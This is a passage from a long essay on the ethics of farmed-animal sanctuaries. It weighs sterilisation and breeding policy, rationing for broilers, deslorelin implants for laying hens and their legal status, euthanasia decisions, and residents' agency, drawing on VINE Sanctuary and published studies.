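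Concern for the young can also be a reason to prevent pregnancy. A chick with two parents from the meat industry inherits their fast-growing body, and Donaldson and Kymlicka note that such animals are prone to aggressive cancers and degenerative diseases if they live to maturity. But Palmer observes, in a footnote about kittens, that sterilisation mainly means some animals never exist, so no actual animal benefits. The argument therefore has to be that it is wrong to bring about a life that will foreseeably be short and painful. This is convincing for broiler chickens and industrial turkeys, but it does not apply to a hardy breed such as the Narragansett turkeys near Kingston, one of whom raised a chick by herself.

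Finally, some keepers want domesticated populations to end. Faunalytics' *Exploring The Ethics Of Spay And Neuter* summarises the reasoning: these animals' dependence on people makes their situation unacceptable even without farming, so people should stop bringing them into existence, partly by sterilising them. Donaldson and Kymlicka say that many sanctuary providers hold this view, but that sanctuaries rarely give it as the public reason for their policy. Gieseke's *Two Farm Animal Sanctuary Models and Their Potential to Provide Justice* (2020) rejects the arguments for ending domesticated breeds, while *In Defence of Extinctionism* defends limiting reproduction to the point of extinction if people cannot meet their duties of care. Sterilising sanctuary residents has almost no effect on the number of domesticated animals, because farms breed billions of them.

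### Nobody sterilises refugees to save places

Donaldson and Kymlicka answer the displacement argument by comparing sanctuaries to refugee camps and homeless shelters. People in these places also take up space that others badly need, but we would strongly oppose sterilising them to keep places free. Human population growth also takes habitat from wild animals, and nobody responds with universal sterilisation. They ask why a shortage of space should justify sterilising animals when it would never justify sterilising people.

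The two cases are very alike in some ways. A vet who castrates a ram to save places operates on him without his consent, for the benefit of strangers. The ram did not cause the shortage, just as refugees did not start the war they fled. Refugee camps also face an emergency, and the people they turn away may die, so keepers cannot use the sanctuaries' emergency to distinguish the two cases. The sanctuaries' emergency has also lasted about forty years, longer than almost any resident lives. Blattner and colleagues suggest that VINE's residents might be freer to manage their own reproduction if farms stopped breeding animals, but a ram castrated because of the emergency will not be alive to benefit when it ends.

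But refugees, unlike ewes, can understand that space is short, use contraception and decide when to have a child, so they can plan their families without being sterilised. Without some control by her keepers, a ewe may have a lamb or two every year. Palmer reports that Donaldson and Kymlicka accept this themselves in their earlier book *Zoopolis* (2011). They write that domesticated animals vary in how far they regulate their own reproduction, and that where animals don't, people may set limits to keep the burden on others reasonable.

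A birth is also a greater burden for a sanctuary than for a refugee camp. Refugee parents do most of the work of raising a child, who will grow up, probably leave and earn a living, whereas keepers have to feed and house a calf until she dies. The victims also differ in what they understand. A woman sterilised against her will may grieve for the children she wanted, and she knows that the authorities thought people like her should not have any. A castrated ram presumably has no such thoughts. He still undergoes surgery and loses whatever he would have enjoyed, but the wrong to him is smaller.

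Donaldson and Kymlicka themselves say that a refugee camp is "not the right comparison" for how a sanctuary should be run, because a camp is temporary and a sanctuary is a home for life. They prefer to compare sanctuaries with residential homes for people with intellectual disabilities. This comparison also works better for breeding, because some residents of such homes cannot plan a family or follow an explanation of contraception. Institutions in several countries once sterilised residents without their consent, and most people now regard this as a grave wrong. It would still be wrong if the aim were to free beds for people on a waiting list. So a ewe's inability to plan does not by itself justify operating on her or on a ram to save places.

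The comparison still allows some birth control. Carers may reasonably help a resident avoid a pregnancy that would endanger her, and they do not have to provide a place for every child that residents might conceive. The comparison counts against irreversible surgery on one individual to make room for another, but much less against taking an egg from a nest, which leaves the hen unharmed and free to lay another.

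Palmer discusses the philosopher David Boonin's argument that sterilisation is defensible because people may impose fairly minor harms on animals when this greatly benefits others. Palmer has two doubts about it. Donaldson and Kymlicka could deny that the loss of reproduction is minor, and it is unclear who benefits when the result is that kittens never exist. A full sanctuary can answer the second doubt, because preventing a birth leaves a place for an existing animal who might otherwise die. Boonin's argument is therefore stronger for sanctuaries than for pet cats. But he also applies it to "relevantly analogous humans", so anyone who uses it to defend castrating rams must either accept the same reasoning for people in care homes or explain why sterilisation harms them much more. Grief and humiliation partly explain the difference, but not for a person too disabled to understand what has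 happened.

The displacement argument alone is therefore a weak justification for castration. The case is much stronger when a fertile male would also endanger frail females, father young with poor prospects or fight with other males, and when separating him would leave him lonely or frustrated. Many males at an ordinary sanctuary probably meet some of these conditions, but keepers should still check whether a particular male does before having him castrated.

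### Sex, parenting and life among generations

Donaldson and Kymlicka also object that a total ban treats reproduction as a single thing, when it involves several separate interests. Animals have interests in attachments and sexual pleasure, in caring for young animals and enjoying their company, and in belonging to a stable community with several generations. A sanctuary can often provide for one of these without the others, and doing so does not always require births.

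Animals can have sex without producing young. Donaldson and Kymlicka mention same-sex contact, other non-reproductive contact and contact between species, which jones calls an "ecology of eros". Hens and roosters can mate as long as someone collects the eggs. For male mammals, a vasectomy would preserve more of their sexual life than castration. The vet cuts the tubes that carry sperm and leaves the testicles, so the male keeps his hormones and can mate without fathering young. Sheep farmers already use vasectomised rams to bring ewes into season. A vasectomy is still surgery without consent, and it would not stop a heavy bull from injuring a small cow by mounting her, or two rams from fighting. But for a ram who gets on with his flock, it would prevent lambs and do him much less harm than castration.

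The evidence that some residents want to raise young is strongest for birds. According to VINE Sanctuary's *Amazing Animals*, a brooding hen sits for three weeks and leaves her eggs only twice a day, for about 15 minutes each time. She clearly wants to stay on her eggs, but it is less clear that she wants chicks, especially if she has never seen any. If she does want chicks, giving her dummy eggs to sit on would not satisfy that wish.

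Adoption can meet some of the interest in parenting. Autumn, an elderly cow at VINE, had lost nine calves to a dairy farm. After their visit, Blattner and colleagues heard from jones that Autumn had adopted a calf called Gemini. Another cow, Coco, used to look after calves and young cows who arrived without their families. These cases show that a cow can be a mother to a calf who has come from a farm, but they do not show how many cows would adopt, because they involve only two cows at one sanctuary, whom keepers noticed because their behaviour was touching.

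A sanctuary can also have several generations without breeding if it takes in young animals. The displacement argument does not count against taking in a rescued calf, because the place still goes to a rescued animal. Keeping families together also helps. Moxie, a cow at VINE, was reunited with her son Maddox after three years apart, and a witness described the reunion as ecstatic. So while farms continue to produce orphans, the interest in living among several generations gives little reason to allow breeding. The interest in raising one's own young gives more reason, but only for residents who want to and can do so safely.

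*Zoopolis* proposes letting such residents have a family first, if they are inclined to, and imposing birth control afterwards. Palmer replies that this would not work for cats. A study of feral cats found an average of 4.1 kittens per litter. Even if each female had only one litter of four, two of them female, each generation would be about twice the size of the last.

The same sum gives very different results for farmed animals. If every sow had one litter of ten piglets, half of them female, each generation would be five times as large as the one before, which no sanctuary could afford. But a cow usually has one calf at a time. If ten cows had one calf each, about five of the calves would be female and would have five calves between them. Each generation would be half the size of the last, and the ten cows would have only about 20 descendants in total. The proposal is therefore hopeless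 for pigs but conceivable for cows, though a sanctuary would still need to find room for those 20 animals and manage a fertile bull. Birds are the easiest, because a keeper can replace most of a clutch with dummy eggs and leave one or two fertile ones.

### Hidden nests at VINE, and a debate in Italy

VINE already allows some births. Its ducks, turkeys and peahen have many places to hide a nest, and some go to great lengths to do so, inside or outside the sanctuary. According to Blattner and colleagues, staff do not interfere if a bird is this determined and seems able to raise young safely. The Open Sanctuary Project, by contrast, calls it irresponsible to allow hidden broods, because predators can easily take a hen on her nest and a few clutches can make the population unmanageable.

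VINE is more reluctant than most sanctuaries to sterilise mammals too. If a fertile male endangers others by continually mounting them, staff separate or sterilise him only as a last resort. VINE sometimes changes the mix of animals instead. When its roosters became so numerous that they began to bully each other, it took in 90 hens, and jones says the atmosphere changed almost overnight. The hens preferred the less violent roosters, so aggression no longer brought status. A sanctuary needs room for 90 hens to do the same, but the result suggests some of the trouble keepers blame on fertile males comes from the mix of animals around them.

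VINE has not shown how much its leniency adds to its population. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) put the sanctuary's population at over 500, so a clutch of ten chicks would add at most two per cent, but Blattner and colleagues do not say how many broods there are. The rule is also a little unfair, because a hen who lays in the coop loses her eggs even if she wants chicks as much as a hen who hides hers well and may keep them. It does nothing for steers and wethers, who were castrated before anyone could find out what they wanted. Still, a bird must show that she wants young and can look after them, which gives VINE better evidence than it would have if it applied one rule to every hen.

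The same disagreement has arisen in Italy, where sanctuaries have multiplied on the North American model. *Sanctuaries as Living Laboratories* (2025), a conference abstract, reports that many Italian sanctuaries choose sterilisation to prevent overpopulation. It contrasts this with their commitment to animals' agency, but leaves open whether sterilisation violates residents' autonomy or is necessary to prevent further harm. Both may be true, since an operation can prevent harm and still wrong the animal who undergoes it.

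International law once treated human reproduction largely as a matter of controlling populations, and later as part of each person's right to health. *Sexual and Reproductive Rights for Domesticated Animals* (2025) argues for the same change for domesticated animals, whose rights would include freedom of choice, association and movement as well as access to health care. Human reproductive rights depend heavily on people making their own decisions, and a ewe cannot decide about contraception. But she can choose whether to spend time with a vasectomised ram, provided that she can get away from him. Keepers would also have to explain what an operation does for the ewe or ram before counting how many sanctuary places it would save.

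## Medical care for bodies bred for production

Apart from operations on healthy animals, such as castrating rams, much of the medical work at a sanctuary treats illnesses caused by the way people bred the animals. Breeders select for meat, eggs or milk during the short time an animal is profitable, and they lose nothing if her body fails later, but nearly all of her life at a sanctuary comes after that period.

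### Past slaughter age

Farmers usually kill broilers, the chickens they raise for meat, at six or seven weeks old. A broiler of that age still cheeps like a chick, though she weighs more than many grown hens. Selective breeding has enlarged her breast muscle and appetite much more than her heart, lungs and leg bones. If she keeps eating as much as she wants, her heart may fail or her legs may give way. A lame bird sits most of the day, gets sores on her feet and breast, and gains more weight. Sanctuary keepers ration broilers' food, keep perches low and bedding deep, and treat the sores and pain.

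Industrial turkeys are larger than broiler chickens but have the same problems. Farmers kill them at a few months old. A male who reaches maturity cannot fly and may struggle to walk because his breast is so heavy. Keepers ration his food, as they do for broilers, and give him soft, dry ground with nothing to jump down from.

Pigs go to slaughter at about six months, when they are less than half grown. An adult of a commercial breed can weigh 300 kilograms, and arthritis is common in old pigs. Keepers control their diet, trim their hooves, bed them on deep straw and hide painkillers in their food. In The Veterinarian's *Vet Ethics*, Simon Coghlan attributes the leg problems of farmed pigs and chickens partly to genes and partly to cramped conditions. Sanctuaries can repair some of the damage from a crate by giving pigs space and exercise, but they cannot change a pig's inherited build.

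A dairy cow gives far more milk than a calf could drink, which commonly leads to udder infections and lameness. Farms often send her to slaughter at five or six. When a cow arrives at a sanctuary still producing milk, keepers dry her off gradually, treat any infection and trim her hooves. She may then live for many more years. Scotty, the oldest of the cattle Blattner and colleagues met in VINE's Commons, lived from 1995 to 2019.

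The best figures are for laying hens, because the egg industry pays for research on them and medical researchers use them to study cancer. A modern hen lays 20 to 30 times as many eggs as the wild red junglefowl, according to the keeper Karina Donhardt (2020), in *Our Experiences with Suprelorin Implants for Rescued Layer Hens*. Each shell takes calcium, some of it from her skeleton. The damage is most visible in the keel, the ridge of the breastbone. Eusemann, Patt and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of Egg Production in the Etiology of Keel Bone Damage*, cite flocks in which up to 97% of hens had keel fractures. Hens with these fractures move less and behave in ways that indicate pain, according to *Keel bone damage and associated physiological parameters in traditional chicken breeds*.

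Breeding seems to be a large part of the cause of keel fractures. *Comparison of keel bone traits, eggshell production, and physiological parameters* (2026) followed 12 commercial hens and 26 hens of two types not bred intensively for laying. Five of the commercial hens broke their keels and none of the others did. If type made no difference, all five fractures would occur among the commercial hens by chance about once in 630 times. The types also differ in other ways, such as the age at which they start to lay, so egg numbers may not fully explain the difference.

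The ovary and oviduct fail too. In *Pet Poultry Basics*, Marcie Logsdon (2025) lists "reproductive disease" as all three of the top three reasons people bring backyard chickens to her veterinary practice. Eggs get stuck, the oviduct becomes inflamed or slips out of the body, and yolk leaks into the abdomen. Ovarian cancer is also common. *Histology of the Ovary of the Laying Hen (Gallus domesticus)* gives an incidence as high as 24% in hens over two years old, and *Polycystic Ovarian Condition May Be a Risk Factor for Ovarian Tumor Development* gives 10 to 20% at three to four years. The risk rises with the number of times a hen has ovulated. Many hens have laid hundreds of eggs before they reach a sanctuary, so some of the harm is already done.

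### The hungry broiler

A keeper rations a broiler by giving her measured meals instead of leaving a full feeder out, and adjusts the portions slowly. The keeper weighs her every week or so and feels the flesh on either side of her keel, because a bird can lose muscle while staying heavy. Pellets are safer than mixed grain because, as Logsdon warns, chickens pick out the parts they like and end up with an unbalanced diet. Leafy greens add bulk with little energy, and scattering them makes the bird walk for her food.

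A broiler on a strict ration also has to eat apart from birds who are allowed more food. This is hard in a mixed community such as VINE's Commons, where a cow, a goat and an alpaca watch for the emus' feeding times and try to steal their special diet. Twice a week, VINE hands out unsold food from a grocery store, and residents gather long before it arrives. The broiler would have to miss these handouts or get a smaller, duller share.

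This leaves her hungry, perhaps for most of her waking life. Farms have the same problem with the parents of broilers, who must live long enough to breed. They severely restrict these birds' food during growth, and the birds respond by pacing before meals and pecking at bare surfaces. A sanctuary hen gets a better diet and much more to do, but she has inherited the same appetite.

Rationing an animal's food is paternalism in the strict sense, because the keeper stops her from eating as much as she wants in order to protect her heart and legs. Holding a hen still to give her an antibiotic is also paternalism, but it lasts a minute. Rationing overrides the animal's will every day until she dies, so it needs a stronger defence.

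Whether rationing gives a hen a better life depends on how much time it adds and how much hunger spoils that time. Suppose, for illustration, that a hen who eats freely lives one year and a rationed hen lives four. If a comfortable day counts as 1 and a hungry day as 1 − *h*, where *h* is the share of the day's value lost to hunger, the rationed life contains more good when 4(1 − *h*) is greater than 1, so *h* must be below three quarters. If the ration adds only one year, *h* must be below a half. Both limits are too strict, because they treat all of the free-eating hen's days as comfortable, and she will probably spend her last months lame or short of breath.

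Weighing the hen's hunger against the years she may gain leaves out that she cannot know why her bowl is empty. A person on a diet can put up with hunger for the sake of a longer life, but the extra years give the hen no comfort while she waits for her next meal. But wanting to eat now doesn't mean she wants to die young. She has no view on the exchange, so someone else has to decide for her.

Most keepers are probably right to ration food, since a bird that can't walk or breathe properly would suffer more each day than a hungry one. But this justifies only as much restriction as a bird's heart and legs need. A keeper who sets one ration for all the large birds and never revises it is no longer acting on evidence about any of them. If a hen walks well and her weight is stable, the keeper can try feeding her a little more. When a hen is old and already failing, rationing can't extend her life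 by much, so there is little reason to keep her hungry.

### The implant that stops laying

Keepers can limit what a broiler eats, but they cannot train a hen to lay fewer eggs. Surgery is a poor way to stop her laying. Removing her one working ovary is too risky because it lies beside a critical artery. A skilled surgeon can take out the oviduct instead, but The Open Sanctuary Project warns that many hens die or never fully recover. If the ovary stays active afterwards, yolks drop into the abdomen. Logsdon is more hopeful about the operation when the hen has no cancer and the vet operates before extensive scar tissue forms.

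The alternative is Suprelorin, an implant about the size of a grain of rice, which a vet injects under the skin between the hen's shoulders. It slowly releases deslorelin, a synthetic version of the hormone GnRH. The brain normally releases GnRH in pulses, and each pulse prompts the pituitary gland to release two hormones that make egg follicles grow and ovulate. Deslorelin arrives continuously, so the receptors in the pituitary stop responding, levels of both hormones fall, and the ovary shuts down. *Chronic Use of Deslorelin in Dogs* reports that in dogs the drug stimulates the reproductive system before suppressing it. Hens also take time to respond, and most who respond lay fewer eggs within a few weeks.

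How long the effect lasts varies a great deal. In *Influence of a Sustained Release Deslorelin Acetate Implant on Reproductive Physiology*, Eusemann, Sharifi and colleagues (2018) gave the weaker of the two available implants to 20 of 40 hens and scanned all 40 weekly for follicles. They also cite an earlier test on two-year-old hens, but it was published only as a conference abstract with few details.

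| Birds | Dose | How long the ovary or laying stopped | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hens who had begun to lay | 4.7 mg | 8 weeks in two hens; at least 16 in one | Eusemann and colleagues |
| Ten hens who had not begun | 4.7 mg | Five had follicles between weeks 9 and 18; five had none by week 18 | Eusemann and colleagues |
| Two-year-old hens | 4.7 mg | Almost 26 weeks | The earlier abstract |
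| Two-year-old hens | 9.4 mg | 45.5 weeks | The earlier abstract |
| Chickens and related birds | Various | 2 weeks to 2 years | The Open Sanctuary Project |

The Open Sanctuary Project takes the trial as a reason to implant hens before they start laying. Half of the treated young hens stayed reproductively inactive until the trial ended. But the untreated young hens did not develop follicles until weeks 6 and 7, so the implant may have delayed laying by only two or three weeks in the treated hens that became active soonest. Implanting before laying starts is also impossible for most rescued hens, which began laying long ago.

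If an implant works for 8 to 16 weeks, a hen needs three to seven a year. The Open Sanctuary Project puts the price of one implant at $90 to more than $600. At $90 each, implants for a single hen cost roughly $290 to $585 a year, which is why some sanctuaries implant only the hens at highest risk.

The benefit to bones looks large. In their second trial, Eusemann and colleagues gave some hens a new implant every 90 days, three times in all, and X-rayed their keels until they were over a year old. The implant cut the risk of a keel fracture by 80%. By the last round, 20 of 26 untreated hens from the high-laying strain had a fracture, against none of eight on deslorelin alone. Only those eight, out of 38, had usable X-rays at that age, because some hens had died, the researchers had killed others for a separate project, and the legs hid the bone in some images. The size of the effect is therefore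 uncertain, but the missing hens are very unlikely to explain all of it.

The evidence on side effects is less clear. Eusemann and colleagues detected no harm in their first trial. Keepers report that after the first implant a hen moults heavily, loses some weight, and is quieter and less interested in food for a few months. Her comb shrinks and turns pale, which can hide anaemia. The Open Sanctuary Project advises caution with seriously ill hens, because the first weeks may be too hard on them and the drug may make some tumours worse. A few healthy hens react badly, and in a few others the implant seems to lose its effect after repeated use.

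In the second trial, the treated hens also moved less and less over the months. The Open Sanctuary Project describes implanted hens as spending more time relaxing and enjoying themselves. That may be true, since a hen who is about to lay becomes restless and searches for a nest. But a hen who feels slightly unwell also sits still, so we can't tell from movement counts alone whether the hens were relaxed or unwell.

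Some keepers object that the implant is one more manipulation of a body that people have manipulated enough. Others answer that no hen agreed to lay so many eggs. Because breeders determined how often she lays, this is a good reply to the objection that the keeper is interfering with nature, though it does not prove that the implant is good for her. She stops laying and also loses the urge to nest. She probably does not miss the urge if it goes with the hormones, and she is much less likely to break her breastbone.

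### A chicken, or this chicken

Many American keepers cannot get the implant lawfully. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classes chickens as a major food species, even hens whose eggs nobody will eat. Vets may give food animals an approved drug in ways its label does not mention if they meet the conditions in FDA's *The Ins and Outs of Extra-Label Drug Use in Animals*. But the American version of the implant, which is for ferrets, never went through ordinary approval. It is on an index of drugs for minor species, a cheaper route that FDA's *Drug Indexing* explains is meant for animals people do not eat. A rule in the Federal Register requires the labels of indexed drugs to state "Extra-label use is prohibited."

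American vets may import deslorelin for parrots and other pet birds, but the rule that allows this does not cover chickens. Logsdon concluded in February 2025 that there was no legal way to implant a hen in the United States, and called this unfortunate because the implant can treat many reproductive disorders. Some vets refuse to prescribe it for hens because of the legal risk. Hens are also outside the label in the European Union and Britain. The approved uses in the European Union are in ferrets, male dogs, young female dogs and male cats, according to *Behavioral Outcomes Associated with Hormonal Sterilization in a Questionnaire-Based Study of Cats* (2026). The British register entry, the Veterinary Medicines Directorate's *Suprelorin 9.4 mg Implant for Dogs and Ferrets*, lists only dogs and ferrets.

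These rules protect people who eat eggs and meat from drug residues. A sanctuary can fairly argue that its residents are never food, though an inspector cannot easily check what becomes of every egg. That argument is weaker for antibiotics, because resistant bacteria can spread from a hen to her keeper without anyone eating her. American vets may not use enrofloxacin, a common drug for pet birds, in chickens outside an approved label. There is a reasonable case for this restriction, even though it limits a hen's treatment to protect the public.

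The shortage has deeper causes than the law. Logsdon tells vets to find out whether the owners want "a chicken, or this chicken". A bird who is struggling to breathe may get a CT scan if her owners want this chicken, but if any chicken will do, the vet may kill her on arrival and open her up, because a quick diagnosis protects the rest of the flock. Farm medicine has developed around the view that animals are replaceable. Few drugs are approved for chickens, and most of those are for treating whole flocks. Since farms kill nearly all their animals young, vets also have few chances to learn what is normal in a ten-year-old hen or how much painkiller a 300-kilogram pig with arthritis can take for years.

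Rosenfeld says sanctuaries fill the gap by doing "undone science", research that a social movement needs but established institutions have not done. Quincy Markowitz, whose studio flat was Heartland's infirmary, nursed sick birds there and also took internships in ornithology. "That's kinda how I learned everything", Markowitz said of the nursing. Lorri Houston knew from Farm Sanctuary that birds from small, loosely regulated businesses brought in more disease than birds from factory farms, which had usually been vaccinated, so she took charge of the quarantine.

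Keepers pass on what they learn. Donhardt published her experience with implants for other people who care for hens. The Open Sanctuary Project credits several chicken rescues for the knowledge behind its guidance, which a vet reviewed. Donaldson and Kymlicka found that smaller sanctuaries share knowledge through informal networks, and that access to expert care varies widely.

The Open Sanctuary Project mentions reports of up to 15 implants in a row in a single chicken who remained in good health. Such reports show that long use is possible, but not how often it goes wrong. Only a hen who does well can reach 15 implants, and keepers are much less likely to tell each other about a hen who died after her second. The laboratory trials had proper comparison groups but did not test long use. In the first one, the researchers killed every hen at 40 weeks old or younger, an age at which a rescued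 hen may not yet have reached a sanctuary.

Farms have no reason to study the implant in old hens, so sanctuaries are almost the only places where anyone could. The Open Sanctuary Project already offers forms for recording laying and implants. If many sanctuaries filled them in for every hen, including untreated hens and those who died early, they could use the records to answer questions about the implant's effects.

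### CoCo's needle check

VINE's cow CoCo once had pneumonia and needed many penicillin injections. Blattner and colleagues report that since then she has let jones and the sanctuary's coordinator, Cheryl Wylie, come near only if they hold out open hands to show that they have no needle.

The injections were paternalistic if she resisted them, as her later behaviour suggests she did. They were also easy to justify. Pneumonia can kill a cow, each injection hurts briefly, and she could not have connected the pain with breathing more easily a few days later. Refusing the needle is different from refusing to recover, which gives her keepers a reason to override her. But that reason would apply equally to any treatment, so they also have to be right that this one is likely to help and that nothing gentler would.

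CoCo's refusal still matters after her keepers have overridden it. She has come to rely on open hands as a sign that she is safe. A keeper could hide a syringe in a pocket and get one easy injection, but CoCo would then learn not to trust open hands, and every later visit would frighten her. If she falls ill again, it would be better to try a drug she can eat, or to inject her openly in a different place, perhaps with a different person giving the injection. This is slower and may need more people to hold her, but she would still be able to tell when she is safe.

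Pediatricians use "assent" for the agreement of a patient too young to give legal consent. An animal can give something similar by coming forward, staying when she could leave, or offering a foot. This counts only if she can refuse, and stillness alone proves little, because a frightened chicken may go limp when held. Pausing to see how the animal responds is more informative. When Rosenfeld held Jaime, the fighting rooster, and scratched his head, Jaime closed his eyes. When the scratching stopped, he looked sideways until it started again. Keepers can pause in the same way when they handle a sore leg, and stop for the day if the animal moves away and the treatment can wait.

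VINE's keepers did accept a refusal from the frail cow who wanted to live with the hill herd instead of on the gentler ground of the Commons. Her case differs from CoCo's pneumonia because she understood what she was asking for. She did not know the chance of breaking a leg on a steep slope, but she did know which cows she wanted to be with. She also asked repeatedly, so it was not a passing mood. And keepers could bring her down again if she struggled, whereas death from untreated pneumonia is irreversible.

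The risk was also mainly her own. If she had carried an infection, moving her could have endangered the herd, and her wish would have counted for less. But she didn't, so the keepers could reasonably let her accept a shorter life in the company she preferred. Whether she did well on the hill or died from a fall in her first month, the outcome alone would not show whether they had decided rightly.

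Miriam Jones, VINE's other founder, lists force-feeding among the things that keep residents from being truly free. A hen who stops eating is a harder case than either cow. She may have a blockage that a vet can clear within a day, in which case tube-feeding keeps her alive to recover. But she may be dying, and then tube-feeding only prolongs her suffering. Her refusal to eat is part of the evidence for deciding which is true.

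### Deciding on euthanasia

The euthanasia that sanctuaries defend is killing an animal for her own sake because the rest of her life would be bad. Some killings called euthanasia do not meet this definition. When a vet kills one sick hen on arrival to find out what threatens the flock, the killing is for the other birds' benefit. The deaths of the birds Heartland could not collect during the bird flu epidemic do not meet the definition either, because many of those birds might have lived well.

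Vets who treat old pets often use a checklist that covers pain, appetite, movement, cleanliness, interest in company, and whether good days still outnumber bad ones. Keepers can ask the same questions about a pig or a hen, but breeding and treatment change what some of the answers mean. Appetite, usually a good sign, is poor evidence that a broiler's life is still good, because her drive to eat is so strong that she may go on eating in severe pain. A hen given an implant to stop her laying eats less and has a pale comb, so a chart meant for laying hens would make her look as if she were failing.

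It is better to compare an animal with her own past. A keeper who has known a cow for years can notice that she no longer goes to meet her friends or has stopped taking her usual place in the sun. Even then, a keeper may judge the setting instead of the animal, as a visitor might when pitying birds who live in an infirmary. Two chickens at VINE went into the sickbay for treatment, recovered, and refused to leave. They settled there with three others.

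Keepers can kill a chicken too early if they mistake a sprain for Marek's disease, a viral infection that causes tumours and paralysis. Its typical sign is lameness in one leg of a bird under a year old, but only an examination after death can confirm it. The outlook for a bird with symptoms is poor, so a keeper who suspects Marek's may think it kind to kill the bird at once. *From Livestock to Companion*, a study of 419 chickens at a Vienna clinic, reports 33 suspected cases. Pathologists examined ten of them and confirmed all ten. This is some evidence that experienced vets can recognise the disease, though the other 23 may have been less obvious cases. Logsdon adds that lameness from Marek's does not improve with rest and pain relief. Trying both for a few days would therefore spare some birds with sprains, provided that the keeper isolates them, since the virus spreads easily.

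People can make a similar mistake with a hen who gasps for breath. She may seem to have a fatal lung infection when the cause is actually fluid from a diseased oviduct pressing on her air sacs, which a vet can sometimes treat.

Sanctuaries can also kill too late. A keeper who has nursed a pig for years may see every good morning as a recovery. Staff who left other jobs to save animals may feel that euthanasia is a betrayal, and a well-known resident may have thousands of followers online. Coghlan, summarising Donaldson and Kymlicka, warns that carers' assumptions about wellbeing can be false, untested or based on convenience. Hope also produces such assumptions. When treatment is expensive, however, sanctuaries may be pushed to kill an animal too early.

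Killing a hen too early permanently takes all the good life she had left, while waiting too long adds suffering that her keeper can still end. When drugs control the pain and the diagnosis is uncertain, waiting a few days is usually worthwhile, because the keeper may learn something and the hen loses little. Waiting is harder to justify when the pain is severe and the drugs do not work. For a 300-kilogram pig who can no longer stand, whom nobody can lift and who cries out when people turn her, waiting may be kind for only a few hours.

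Keepers can guard against wishful thinking by agreeing with the vet beforehand on what would count as improvement, and by when. For a lame turkey, the goal might be walking to his food unaided by Friday. Someone less attached to him can then check whether he does. An examination after death will sometimes show that he could have recovered, or that he had been in pain for longer than anyone thought. His keepers will need to know this when the next turkey goes lame.

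## What residents can choose, and how anyone can tell

A keeper who watches a sick pig for signs that she still enjoys her life is using the pig's behavior to judge what she wants. Healthy residents also show what they want throughout the day, by where they lie down, whom they follow and what they walk away from. How much these choices matter depends on how many options keepers leave open and whether people read the signs correctly.

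### Paddling pools and whole lives

In their study of VINE, Blattner and colleagues define agency as affecting the world in ways that reflect one's own desires or will. This is narrower than the loosest sense of the word, in which anything that has effects has agency, including a tornado. An act doesn't have to be planned to count. Much of what people do out of habit is still their own doing, so a cow who wanders to her usual patch of shade is exercising agency too. A cow who slips on ice is not, because her fall doesn't reflect anything she wants.

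Blattner and colleagues add a social condition from the political theorist Sharon Krause. Someone's ability to act on her wishes depends partly on how others respond to them, which Krause calls "uptake". People may ignore the wishes of a member of a despised group even when nobody obstructs or threatens her. Farmed animals get almost no uptake, since people who assume that a hen has no wishes do not look for them. Blattner and colleagues offer uptake as a supplement to other kinds of freedom, so a keeper who listens to a hen may still wrong her by interfering with her.

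Donaldson and Kymlicka distinguish choices by how much of a life they affect. Micro-agency is choice within a way of life that someone else has fixed. One duck at VINE avoided the big pond but enjoyed swimming in a children's paddling pool, so the keepers let him use one. He chose where to swim but not whether to live at a sanctuary. Macro-agency is choice between ways of life. The VINE ducks and chickens who come and go as they please and live partly wild can compare regular meals and a guarded coop with a riskier life outside.

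Dependent agency is acting on one's own will with the help of others who notice and respond to it. Donaldson and Kymlicka take the idea from theorists of intellectual disability, who argue that people who need help to carry out their wishes are still acting on their own will. Autumn, the elderly cow who adopted a calf at VINE, dislikes the bustle of the morning feed. She waits until the other animals have left the barn, then goes in to eat the grain that the coordinator, Cheryl Wylie, has saved for her. Autumn devised this routine herself, but it depends on Wylie saving the grain.

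Many choices fall between micro-agency and macro-agency. Shadow, a sheep at VINE, lives with the alpacas instead of the other sheep, which changes his company all day but not his food or shelter. The frail cow who asked to join the hill herd changed her companions, her terrain and how often she saw people. The birds who go partly wild change nearly everything about their lives, and they need the least help because they can get past the fence. The largest choices at VINE are therefore available mainly to residents who can fly or squeeze through a gap, regardless of what the others might want.

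The philosopher Alasdair Cochrane doubts that animals need macro-agency. Donaldson and Kymlicka report his argument that animals cannot form and revise a conception of a good life, so people may make the fundamental decisions for them as long as they satisfy the animals' basic interests. They reply that he makes the matter too intellectual, because many people and animals find out how they want to live by trial and error. Cochrane could accept this and still say that a cow is no worse off if her keeper picks the better life for her. But even if macro-agency has no value in itself, the keeper has to know which life is better, and keepers who never let residents try other ways of living have poor evidence about what suits them.

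### Are the small freedoms fake?

VINE's co-founder Miriam Jones judges sanctuaries severely, including her own. In a 2014 chapter that Donaldson and Kymlicka quote, she calls the small daily freedoms of sanctuary life "fake freedoms". She argues that residents do not live on their own terms because of the fences, the routines and the treatment that keepers force on them. Keepers, she says, routinely make decisions that, as ethical people, they "should find extremely problematic". She says only that VINE's residents are "as free as possible", a phrase she says she chooses deliberately.

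Donaldson and Kymlicka answer that micro-agency is "neither fake nor trivial". They agree with Jones that most sanctuaries give residents little chance to explore different ways of life, but think her charge depends partly on how one understands a fence. In an intentional community, they argue, a boundary regulates members' dealings with the larger society and gives them the security to take part in life inside. Their model is Botton Village in Yorkshire, where about 150 of the 280 inhabitants have intellectual disabilities. Citing a study by Randell and Cumella, Donaldson and Kymlicka report that feeling safe in the village gives these residents the confidence to go out, make friends and try different kinds of work.

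Jones is wrong if "fake" means that residents do not get what they choose, because the duck does swim in his pool. She has a much better case if it means that keepers can withdraw the freedom whenever they like, since the duck has a pool only while someone is willing to fill it. Seeing the fence as a source of security does not answer this point, because the same people still control the gate. The example of Botton does not answer it either, because many residents there can say when the rules no longer suit them.

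Jones may also mean that small freedoms mislead people about the large ones. A prisoner can make a real choice of library book, but a prison governor who cited that choice as proof of the prisoner's liberty would be deceiving visitors. This is a good warning to sanctuary keepers and donors, though it gives no reason to value the small freedoms less.

The disagreement matters most at a small sanctuary that cannot offer its residents macro-agency. If small freedoms are worthless, its keepers have no reason to provide paddling pools. The Open Sanctuary Project's *An Introduction to Fostering Agency in Farmed Animals at Your Animal Sanctuary* concedes that full agency is "impossible" for residents in captivity but still asks keepers to provide as much as they can. It advises them to let an animal approach first and to wait for a clear request before touching her. A resident who can end a neck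 scratch by walking away controls that contact, even though she controls very little else in her life.

### Four days at VINE

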